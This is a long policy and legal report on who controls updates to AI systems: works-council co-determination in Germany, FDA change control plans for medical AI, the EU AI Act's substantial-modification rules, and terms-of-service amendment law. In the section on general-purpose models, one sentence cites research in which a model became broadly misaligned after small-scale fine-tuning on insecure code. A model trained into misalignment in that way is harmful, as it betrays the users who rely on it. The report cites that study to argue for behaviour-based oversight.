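| Small fixes | No notice of pure security and stability updates | Possible exemption for minor changes such as bug fixes |
| Information | Employer reports other updates and may pass on the provider's description; it must always report new content modules | Standard profile of each new AI application, with its purpose, data and expected effects |
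| New agreement | Needed if an update fundamentally changes matters subject to co-determination or regulated in the agreement | Depends on the agreed criteria |
| During a dispute | The update may roll out provisionally | Possible temporary toleration, with monitoring by a joint expert group |

The Bitkom guide also describes a three-colour scheme for introducing new systems, which employers already use for other software. The employer only has to inform the council before introducing a minimal-risk green system. A yellow system needs approval from a special AI committee, and a high-risk red system needs approval from the general works council, which represents several workplaces of one company.

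The scheme classifies systems when they are introduced, but the same questions could be asked again after each major update. A writing assistant might go from green to red once it can assess employees and the employer starts using it to do so. Without a second classification, it would still be labelled green.

The Bavarian model solves the problem of too many requests, but it leaves the employer with most of the control. The employer first judges whether a change is "fundamental" and may rely on the provider's own description of the update, so if the provider does not mention a change in behaviour, the council is unlikely to hear of it. The exemption for security updates can also hide changes that employees would notice. For example, an employer could treat even Fable 5's new filter, with its extra false alarms, as a pure security update and not tell the council.

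The rule on disputes matters most. Under the model, a joint arbitration board has a month to meet after one side requests it and another month to find a solution. The two sides move on to legal procedures, such as the conciliation committee, only after that. The disputed update may stay in use throughout. A company using OpenAI's chat-latest alias could be on the next version before the board had finished discussing the previous one.

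The Bavarian model offers alternative wording that lets negotiations delay the launch of a new system, with deadlines and an escalation procedure. It offers no such alternative for updates, but a works council could ask for one, such as a short suspension of new monitoring functions only. Both documents come from the employers' side, so they probably show the outcome employers want rather than what councils usually obtain.

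Temporary toleration, which the Bitkom guide suggests for new systems when negotiations are difficult, seems a fairer compromise for updates whose effects nobody can predict. The council lets the employer use the system for a limited time and in return may monitor and audit the results before the two sides agree on permanent rules. For an update, this would give the council evidence from its own workplace as well as the provider's description.

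### Who has a works council

A study by the German Economic Institute, an employer-friendly research body, found works councils in only 7% of German workplaces, mainly in large companies. Councils represent one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb*. If the law relied on works councils alone to control AI updates, it would leave two-thirds of private-sector employees unprotected.

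Employees can found a council where there is none. But heise's *Digitalization & AI* reports that between 2020 and 2022 employers obstructed, or tried to obstruct, 21.2% of first-time elections and other attempts to establish a council. Meanwhile, the share of companies using AI rose from 20% to 36% in a year, according to a 2025 survey by Bitkom.

Even a strong council represents only the people who work for the company. It has no mandate from customers who talk to the company's chatbot. Job applicants can't vote for the council, though it may influence the rules for selecting them. Its agreements usually don't cover senior executives either.

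Some union-side experts therefore doubt that each workplace should have to solve these problems alone. Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards above company level will be essential in the medium term. Klengel directs a labour law institute at the trade union movement's Hans Böckler Foundation. Common standards would be especially useful for updates, because a provider often sends the same change to thousands of companies and few councils have the time or expertise to examine it separately.

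### The dispute over delay

German employers complain that co-determination is too slow. In September 2026, their national confederation, the BDA, called for employers to be allowed to make provisional decisions in especially urgent cases without the works council's consent or a ruling from the conciliation committee. The BDA also wants deadlines for negotiations. Its president, Rainer Dulger, warned that lost orders and delayed digitalisation eventually put jobs at risk.

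Bitkom (2021) made the same demand before today's chatbots existed, asking parliament to restrict number 6 to its original purpose. That would presumably limit the right to devices that employers install in order to monitor people, which would exclude most AI assistants.

Unions want to keep the existing rights. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the BDA's proposals and objected to treating works councils and their rights as a "nice-to-have", according to the news agency report *IG Metall* (2026). The Federal Council, which represents the state governments, had earlier sought to go beyond the present law. In a resolution after the Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT, it called on the federal government to secure the councils' role in handling employee data, particularly as companies use more AI. It argued that digitalisation had left councils without an effective say in all key business decisions,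 heise reports.

The employers' complaint about AI updates is strongest when a security hole must be closed the same day. But works agreements can already exempt such fixes, and the Bavarian model does. Its rule on provisional rollout also gives employers by contract much of what the BDA wants written into law. Unlike a law, the contract needs the works council's signature, and the council can ask for audit rights or shorter deadlines in return.

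If the law let employers install updates before the works council agreed, any harm would also be hard to undo. By the time a committee ruled against a new logging function, the employer would already have collected the data and perhaps used them. The existing legal claim to end an unlawful situation doesn't reverse that. An urgency rule limited to fixes for security holes and faulty versions would avoid most of this problem, because few of those fixes give the employer new information about its staff.

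The government's current reform does not appear to resolve the dispute. The coalition agreed on changes to employment law in July 2026, and in November the labour minister, Alexander Schweitzer, sent a draft to the other ministries. The draft strengthens co-determination but lets employers use fixed-term contracts for longer, according to *Koalitionsvereinbarung vor Umsetzung* (Schulze, 2026). *Lang kritisiert Ausweitung sachgrundloser Befristungen* (2026) reports that the Green politician Ricarda Lang welcomed the stronger co-determination and criticised the rest. The German term she used, Unternehmensmitbestimmung, refers to employee representation on company boards, which is a separate right from a works council's say over software.

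In December 2026, unions and employers agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

### European rules on changes to workplace algorithms

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries or rides. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. EU law already requires many employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about important decisions. As Gehrmann and colleagues explain, the directive extends this duty to decisions that are likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to change their use substantially.

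Consultation is weaker than co-determination because the platform has to explain its plans and listen, but can go ahead even if the workers' representatives object. But the directive covers more than monitoring. Platforms must regularly evaluate, together with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to overturn its decisions. Suppose an update gave older couriers fewer orders. The evaluation could reveal this even if the platform had collected no new data and had considered the update too small for consultation.

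In December 2025 the European Parliament proposed a similar duty for workplaces generally. Employers would have to consult workers when they introduce or update systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, working conditions, the allocation of tasks or working time. The duty would cover a retrained model that draws up shift plans, whether or not it can monitor anyone.

However, the proposal could cover too much. As the Bitkom guide summarises it, the duty depends on what the system does, regardless of what an update changes. An employer might then have to consult workers about every bug fix in its scheduling software, and both sides would soon treat consultation as a formality. A materiality threshold like the one in medical research would help. The European Commission planned to address the subject in a Quality Jobs Act, which it intended to propose by the end of 2026.

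The EU AI Act leaves German co-determination in place. For high-risk systems, which include most AI that selects applicants or evaluates employees, the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. The Act doesn't give the workforce a vote on substantial modifications to the system.

### Worse or biased answers

Section 87(1) no. 6 works best when an update gives the employer a new way to monitor staff. A new activity report, a searchable archive of prompts or a productivity score would give a works council good reason to demand negotiations. Such functions are also fairly easy to notice, because someone in the company has to switch them on or learn to use them.

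If an update makes a model worse but the system records the same data as before, number 6 probably gives the council no right to stop it. This would apply if a provider retrained the model that drafts replies to customers and the new version made more mistakes about refunds, even if employees had to apologise for the model's errors and some got bad ratings because of them. It would also apply if a hiring model started to reject more women, or if an internal assistant began to refuse questions about parental leave.

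Other rights cover part of this gap. The works council must approve guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, even when the employer used AI to draw them up. Gehrmann and colleagues tell employers to expect questions about the underlying data, because councils worry about bias. But a new model may apply the same written guidelines differently, which gives the council no new text to approve. The council can also seek rules to protect employees' health, for example against the stress of constant monitoring. It also has a general duty to check compliance with laws and agreements that protect employees.

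A council can do more through its own agreement with the employer. In the Bavarian model, an update needs a new agreement if it fundamentally changes anything the existing agreement has substantive rules on. An annex lists suggested topics for such rules, including measures against discrimination and continuing checks of the system's output. If the two sides agree on a maximum error rate, or on equal treatment of certain groups, a large change in either could reopen negotiations even without any new monitoring. But the employer doesn't have to accept such terms, because the law requires it to negotiate only where co-determination applies, and a general framework agreement on AI is voluntary.

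The council also needs evidence that the output has changed. The employer must hand over the documents it has but need not create new ones at the council's request. If neither the provider nor the employer has compared the new version with the old, there may be no results to hand over. A works agreement can solve this by requiring the employer, before each major update, to run a fixed set of cases from its own workplace on both versions and show the council the answers from each.

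## Change plans approved in advance: the US Food and Drug Administration and the EU AI Act

A works council negotiates over new software for the staff who elected it, but patients have no such representative when a hospital's diagnostic software changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may make an important change. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve changes that the manufacturer has not yet developed, if a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists them. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned from the start.

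### Why a changed device normally needs a new application

The FDA authorises medical devices by three main routes. A manufacturer can seek clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. On every route, the FDA assesses the device as it is at the time of review.

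A manufacturer that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. The rule for the riskiest devices is stricter and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers only have to document smaller changes to cleared devices in their own records. The FDA's guidance on software changes generally treats updates that only strengthen cybersecurity as smaller changes, so a hospital rarely has to wait for the regulator before installing a security patch.

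The FDA has long had evidence that changes to software are risky. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), it reported that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of those 242 recalls (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after the device's initial production and distribution. The figures are old and don't show how many changes went well, but they suggest that a regulator can infer little about the safety of later versions from a good first one.

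Requiring a new application for every important change can also delay useful updates, especially for AI, which developers can improve by retraining it on new data. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from reaching patients. If a new version of a hospital monitor would catch more emergencies, the old version will keep missing them while the new one is under review.

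Congress responded in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is codified in Title 21 of the U.S. Code. Under this section, a manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unsafe device authorised by promising to improve it later. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the device does not function as intended.

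The section also limits how far products can move away from what the FDA has examined. A manufacturer that uses another device as its predicate must compare its product with the version of that device the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the device's plan. Otherwise, successive products could build on updates the agency had never reviewed individually. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

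### What a plan contains

The FDA explains what it expects in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The new version removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group (2025) in *RA/QA News Roll*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), shows that the new version kept the three-part plan and the six worked examples. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may propose other ways to satisfy the law, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

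The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes may improve accuracy through retraining, make the software work with more scanners or cameras, or adapt it to a group of patients for whom data was previously too limited. The plan should state how often updates will occur, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

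The second part, the *modification protocol*, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. The manufacturer first describes how it will collect new cases and keep the test cases away from the developers, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen without improving on new ones. The test data should represent the patients the device will be used on, in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

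The protocol then sets out the rules for retraining, including which parts of the model may change and when the manufacturer will retrain it. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data or signs that patients have begun to differ from those in the original data.

For the performance evaluation, the manufacturer chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It must check both what it meant to improve and functions that the change might damage. It also compares the new version with both the previous version and the original device. If it compared only with the previous version, a series of small losses could each pass and add up to a large one.

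The last part of the protocol, the update procedure, covers how the manufacturer will install the new version, explain it to users and monitor it in practice. In an appendix, the FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back the update.

The third part of the plan is the *impact assessment*, which describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the protocol will control those risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes. Retraining a monitor to ignore weak warning signs and connecting it to a cheaper sensor might each be safe alone, but together they could cause it to miss an emergency.

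### From a planned change to a release

One of the guidance's examples is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on more data, provided the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the software still detects almost as many real emergencies as the original. The plan must define "almost" as a number, called a non-inferiority margin.

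The manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the software. It doesn't have to send the FDA a new application.

If the new version fails the test, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This rule stops the company from lowering the pass mark after seeing a disappointing result.

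In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so it must submit a new application. The guidance gives similar pairs of examples for all six devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
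| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability in advance |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Thermal cameras, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for a specific group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some children |
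| Feeding tube X-ray software | Finding more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Imaging system for cancer | Faster processing with the same accuracy | New patient groups, or a different drug dose |

The ventilator and ultrasound examples show how strict the system is. The ventilator's manufacturer makes the change it planned but can't use the planned method to establish the correct answers, so the permission no longer applies. The ultrasound software gets better for some children, but the permission doesn't cover that improvement because the manufacturer hadn't planned for it. A company that releases such changes anyway is generally selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop the sales.

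### Who agrees and who is told

The FDA approves the plan on the public's behalf, and patients don't have to agree to it or to any update made under it. Patients have had some influence on the general policy. In October 2020 a patient advisory committee made recommendations to the agency on medical AI, and a year later the FDA held a public workshop on transparency for patients, caregivers and healthcare providers. Neither involved asking individual patients for renewed consent, which researchers may need from trial participants when a study changes.

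Users have a stronger claim to information about updates than to a say in them. The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes and the tests they must pass, although manufacturers can withhold trade secrets.

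The "user" in these rules is often a doctor or nurse. A patient whose scan the software processes may never see the labelling, and the guidance doesn't require a hospital to tell her about the update. This fits Hatherley and Sparrow's view that doctors needn't normally tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation. The arrangement is less satisfactory for a patient who gets different results from two versions and mistakes the difference for a change in her health.

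In the appendix to its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patient data on the updated model, and whether they will tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. It also asks whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, and whether they can opt out of the update. But these are questions for manufacturers to consider, and the FDA notes that not all of them apply to every device. A manufacturer could presumably get its plan authorised without letting users opt out.

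### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change plan. The first version used only the scan, while the second also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If that measurement is missing, the software uses the old model.

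*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Specialists had already determined whether each patient had the disease, nearly always with the help of surgical tissue samples. The new version correctly identified 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0% with the old version, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

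The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points, so the new version would pass if the statistics ruled out a loss of ten points or more on either measure. It passed easily. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points for finding the disease and from −0.5 to +3.7 for ruling it out. The update probably did little harm, but because both intervals include zero, the results don't establish that it helped.

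The published percentages also imply that the two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and that the new version was right about eight of them. The other two would have received a correct result from the old version but got a wrong one from the new version. The plan permits this trade because its criteria for updates are overall rates.

The margin was also generous. The study included 83 patients with the disease, so ten points means missing about eight more of them. A statistician may consider this reasonable for a small study, but patients asked for consent might want a tighter limit. They might also ask why both versions found only 11.8% of cases among people whose lung capacity was still well preserved. The plan protected those patients against a worse version but didn't require the company to improve detection for them.

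Most of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and 85.7% of the patients were white, so the study isn't an independent test of how the update performs elsewhere. But it does show that a company can compare two versions on the same cases, against limits it set beforehand, and publish the result, though users of commercial chatbots rarely get anything comparable.

### How many devices have a plan, and what recalls show

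Most medical AI still has no change plan. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. The share may have risen since, because the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. Other countries are also taking up the idea, and in 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

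There is little evidence yet on whether devices with change plans are safer. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation.

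Those early recalls complicate the argument for controlling updates. Some may have followed a faulty update, as many did in the 1990s, but others probably involved faults that were in the device from the start. A change plan would not catch these original faults. It could even make them harder to find, because the manufacturer compares each new version with the original, and both would contain any fault that the first round of testing missed.

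Outsiders can't easily check that first round. Only 43.5% of the public summaries for devices from 2024 reported the sex of the patients in the data, and only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. If a device works badly for older women and its maker never tested it on enough of them, the maker could keep a promise that no update will reduce the device's overall accuracy while it continues to work badly for them.

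### Risks that don't come from any single update

In 2019, the year the FDA proposed change plans, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen questioned the focus on updates. Their *Science* paper, *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, argued that regulators should give priority to monitoring risks continuously. A regulator that examines only updates would miss the ways an unchanged model can become less reliable, such as when its patients become older or sicker than those in the training data, or when a new treatment changes what a symptom means.

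The same four researchers went further in *The need for a system view* (2020), which the FDA's guidance cites. They argued that regulators treat medical AI software as a product, although its safety depends on a larger system that includes the staff who use it, their training and how the hospital organises its work.

Suppose the update to the intensive care monitor reduces false alarms exactly as planned. Nurses come to trust the monitor and look in on patients less often, and the hospital cuts a post on the night shift. The software misses the same small share of emergencies as before, but now nobody else notices them. Patients would be less safe even though the software would still pass every test in the plan.

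The FDA can reply that a change plan is only one part of its oversight. In its guidance, it expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after each update, look for worse performance in particular groups of patients and consider whether tests on stored data are enough or people need to try the device. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance on AI devices, issued by the agency in 2025, that covers monitoring for drift in the data after release. The critics accept that regulating the whole system would be difficult. The FDA has no authority over a hospital's night shifts, and a manufacturer can't predict them.

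This reply deals fairly well with changes in patient data but less well with changes in staff behaviour, which a manufacturer may never see. The criticism justifies adding monitoring, but it is a poor reason to stop checking updates, because a faulty update can reach every hospital on the same day, while habits change slowly and differently in each one. Chatbots that search the web likewise need testing both at each release and between releases.

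### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 43(4), the provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either alter the system's intended purpose or affect its compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

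For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) adds an exception much like a PCCP. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider planned them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. One company might write that it will retrain its hiring model every quarter and release the new version only if rejection rates for men and women are within two percentage points of each other. Another might write only that its model will "improve performance over time". If both descriptions count, the second company could make almost any change without it being treated as a substantial modification.

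The FDA reviews every PCCP before authorising it. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring systems, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Authorities can demand the documents later and can act against a system that breaks the rules, but nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes first. The AI Act's exception therefore gives job applicants weaker protection than the FDA's gives American patients, even though the two look alike.

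In Europe, many medical AI devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules are separate from the AI Act and have no direct equivalent of its "substantial modification". A manufacturer may therefore have to decide twice, by different criteria, whether the same update needs a new assessment.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design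 later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and to describe updates made after it as minor.

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines for these rules, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the legal provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk, meaning risks on the scale of the whole EU market, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

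The rule is convenient because companies can calculate this number before they start, but the number indicates very little about how the model will behave. Betley and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with a small amount of training on insecure code, which would fall far below the threshold. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training. Some researchers have therefore proposed triggers that depend on how a model behaves.

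The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider. Under the guidelines, any later training the provider does on the same model is part of that model's life cycle, however much computing power it uses. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, for the most powerful models, continue to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't have to seek a new authorisation. The Act's rules on general-purpose models contain nothing like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, even though millions of people use chatbots that change every few weeks.

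### Could a chat model have a change plan?

Medicine offers no precedent for a change plan that covers an open-ended chat model. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had published a discussion paper in August saying that such devices "may introduce unique risks" compared with other medical AI. In the paper, which isn't guidance, the FDA asks 26 questions, including how to monitor the devices after release (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

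A PCCP depends on knowing what the device is for. The intensive care monitor has one purpose, and its manufacturer can judge an update by two numbers. People use a chat model to write code, draft complaints, practise Spanish and talk about a divorce. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative systems accept open-ended requests and can respond differently to similar ones. A provider can account for this variation by asking each question many times and comparing the averages. The larger problem is that no list of test questions covers everything people rely on the model for.

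The provider would also struggle to list its changes, because it can plan to make a model better at mathematics but can't specify everything else that the training will alter. The FDA's type of plan relies on the manufacturer to name the likely side effects and test for them, but with a chat model, some of the most important side effects may be unexpected.

A more realistic plan would list what must not get worse. A provider could commit to releasing an update only if the new version responds to people in a mental health crisis at least as well as the old one, makes no more errors about medicines and is no more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The provider could change anything else. This would use the most transferable part of the modification protocol, the duty to test functions that the update wasn't supposed to affect. A model could still get worse at something missing from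 the list, so the provider would need to monitor complaints and extend the list after each failure.

Value drift is harder to plan for than errors. The FDA accepts changes that are meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and doctors broadly agree on what that means for an alarm. People don't agree on whether a chatbot should be warmer, or more willing to argue about politics. A plan could limit how much one update may change such traits, but choosing the limits would require a judgement about what users want. Users or their representatives could consent to the limits once, much as biobank donors give broad consent, and the provider would have to ask again only if it wanted to exceed them. Someone independent would still have to check that the provider stayed within the limits.

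Plans are much more feasible for a specific product built on a chat model. An insurer's claims assistant has a definite purpose, and the insurer can test each new version on a fixed set of old claims. But the insurer doesn't control the model. The FDA's discussion paper raises the same problem for medical devices and suggests that model providers could file technical information with the agency for device makers to rely on. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves.

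Each company that builds on the model would therefore have to repeat its own tests whenever the provider released a new version, and keep using the old version until the new one passed. When an update fails its tests, the FDA's rule is to leave the existing software in place. The maker of a heart monitor can easily do this, but a company that rents its model can do it only while the provider keeps the old version available.

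## Changing terms of service: notice, continued use and the right to leave

A provider's contract with the customer largely determines whether it has to keep an old model available, or even announce that it has replaced it. For most people who use a chatbot, that contract is the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account. The provider wrote the terms and nearly always reserved a right to change them. Courts have limited that right, but mostly in disputes over changes to a contract's wording, such as a new fee or arbitration clause, and a model update usually leaves the wording unchanged.

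### How a company changes an online contract

Changing terms of service starts with a clause in the original contract that lets the company amend it later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007) gives a typical version, which lets the company do this at any time "by posting the amended terms" on its website. The company then publishes the new terms and, if it is careful, tells customers by email or in the app. It treats anyone who keeps using the service after a certain date as having agreed.

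In US contract law, new terms are only an offer until the customer accepts them. Customers can accept through their conduct as well as by signing, so disputes are about which conduct counts and what the customer must have known beforehand. Courts apply state law, which for the large AI providers is often California's because their terms specify it.

In *Douglas v. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limited how companies can change their contracts with customers. Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from America Online, and Talk America later took over the business. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website without telling customers. It added charges, a ban on class actions and an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Douglas paid automatically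 by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site. The court held that he could not have accepted an offer he didn't know about, as Kim (2007) explains in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website*. Customers have no duty to keep checking for changes, since they would have to visit the site every day and compare every word with their existing contract.

Companies can try to get around this with a stronger clause. When Stover subscribed to a credit score service from Experian in 2014, she agreed that using its products, or even visiting its website, would commit her to whatever terms applied when she did so. She cancelled that year and visited the site again in 2018. According to Justia's summary of *Stover v. Experian Holdings, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that such a clause works only if both sides have notice that the terms have changed and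 an opportunity to review them. *Continued Access to Service Not Sufficient to Bind User to New Terms*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's warning that without that rule, companies could bind people to new terms "daily, or even hourly". Stover still couldn't take her claim to court, because the 2014 terms she had accepted also required arbitration.

### When continued use counts as agreement

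Companies that do send a notice can more easily hold users to new terms. In the Ninth Circuit case *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), two women, one suing as Jane Doe, alleged that stalkers had used Tile's small tracking devices to follow them. Both had accepted earlier versions of Tile's terms. In October 2023 Tile emailed all account holders a link to new terms with a more explicit arbitration clause, and told them that using its apps on or after 26 November would mean they agreed. One of the women found the email in her spam folder the following January, when she went looking for it. Doe never knew that Tile had sent it, and in March 2024 she downloaded the app to search for her alleged stalker's tracker.

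The court held that both women had agreed to the new terms. They had given Tile their email addresses and should have expected news about their accounts there, and the email had a clear subject line and a visible link. Tile sent no other notice, though it could have shown a pop-up the next time each woman opened the app. The court counted this against Tile but thought the other factors outweighed it. Tile's old terms had also promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section "unless you expressly agree to them", but the court decided that using the app after such an email was express agreement.

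In *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, the law professor Goldman criticises the decision. He argues that the judges should have asked how the old terms described the amendment process, since that affects what a reasonable customer would look out for. He also points out that an email may go to an inactive address or be blocked by a server's filters. The decision is not binding precedent, and the court added that a mass email won't be enough in every case.

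Five months later, three other Ninth Circuit judges reached the opposite result in an employment dispute, *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). The company had sent Scott Rickes four emails about an arbitration agreement but had no record of him opening any of them. It argued that he had accepted the agreement by staying in his job and not opting out within 45 days. The court said that silence is not assent, and that people normally accept electronic terms by doing something, such as clicking a button. This decision isn't binding precedent either.

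Differences in the facts explain part of the contrast. Tile's customers had accepted earlier terms and then did what the email said would count as agreement, while Rickes only kept working. But Doe opened the app to look for a stalker's device and would presumably have done so whatever the new terms contained, so her conduct revealed little about her wishes. Medical researchers may also sometimes treat continued attendance as consent, but only after the participant has heard what changed.

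German law gives continued use much less weight. In April 2021 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on the standard terms of Postbank, a large retail bank, after a consumer association sued. Postbank would propose a change at least two months ahead and treat customers who did not object in time as having agreed, although they could also close their accounts. The court held the clauses invalid in contracts with consumers because they set no limit on what the bank could change. Postbank could have used a customer's silence to change the core terms of the contract, including the price, and a change of that size needs a real agreement between the two sides. In November 2024 the same court decided that a savings bank's customer hadn't agreed to new account fees by continuing to use the account.

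A German court could apply the reasoning in the Postbank case to an AI provider whose terms let it change anything in the contract unless the user objects. The ruling doesn't forbid every clause that treats silence as consent, because it concerned banks and the court objected especially to how broad the clauses were. After the ruling, banks had to ask millions of customers for explicit agreement. Many were slow to answer, and some banks threatened to close their accounts. So a company that must obtain active consent can still put a lot of pressure on people to give it.

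### What providers promise about the model

In all of these cases, the company needed the customer's agreement. Tile wanted to hold its customers to a new arbitration clause, so it had to show that they had accepted it. A provider that retrains a model changes the software on its own servers, and the next answer comes from the new version. It isn't trying to hold customers to a new term, so notice would matter legally only if the contract or some law required it.

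The main consumer terms of three large providers separate changes to the contract from changes to the service. The table describes specific dated versions for US users, and later versions may differ.

| Provider | Changing the terms | Changing the service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | At least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user; others apply once posted | Allowed for reasons that include law, safety and ordinary development; no notice period for a changed model; notice and a refund of unused prepayments if OpenAI ends a service |
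| Anthropic, October 2025 | Continued use after Anthropic posts new terms, or otherwise gives notice, counts as agreement | Allowed at any time without notice; Anthropic aims to give notice before it ends a service |
| Google, May 2024 | Reasonable notice of material changes, except for new features and emergencies | Reasonable notice of material changes that harm people's use, except in emergencies |

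Google's terms are the most generous here because Google promises notice of some changes to the service itself. But Google initially decides whether a new model harms anyone's use, and it may not know. Under OpenAI's terms, a user would get a month's notice of a harmful new liability clause but might get no notice that a model had become worse at arithmetic.

The central gap in governing updates by contract is that a model's behaviour can change while the contract stays the same. When OpenAI re-points its chat-latest alias, developers who call it get a different model under the same agreement. The Ninth Circuit thought it absurd that a company might change a customer's terms daily or even hourly. A provider can change a system prompt that often, and users have no grounds to object under the cases on terms of service.

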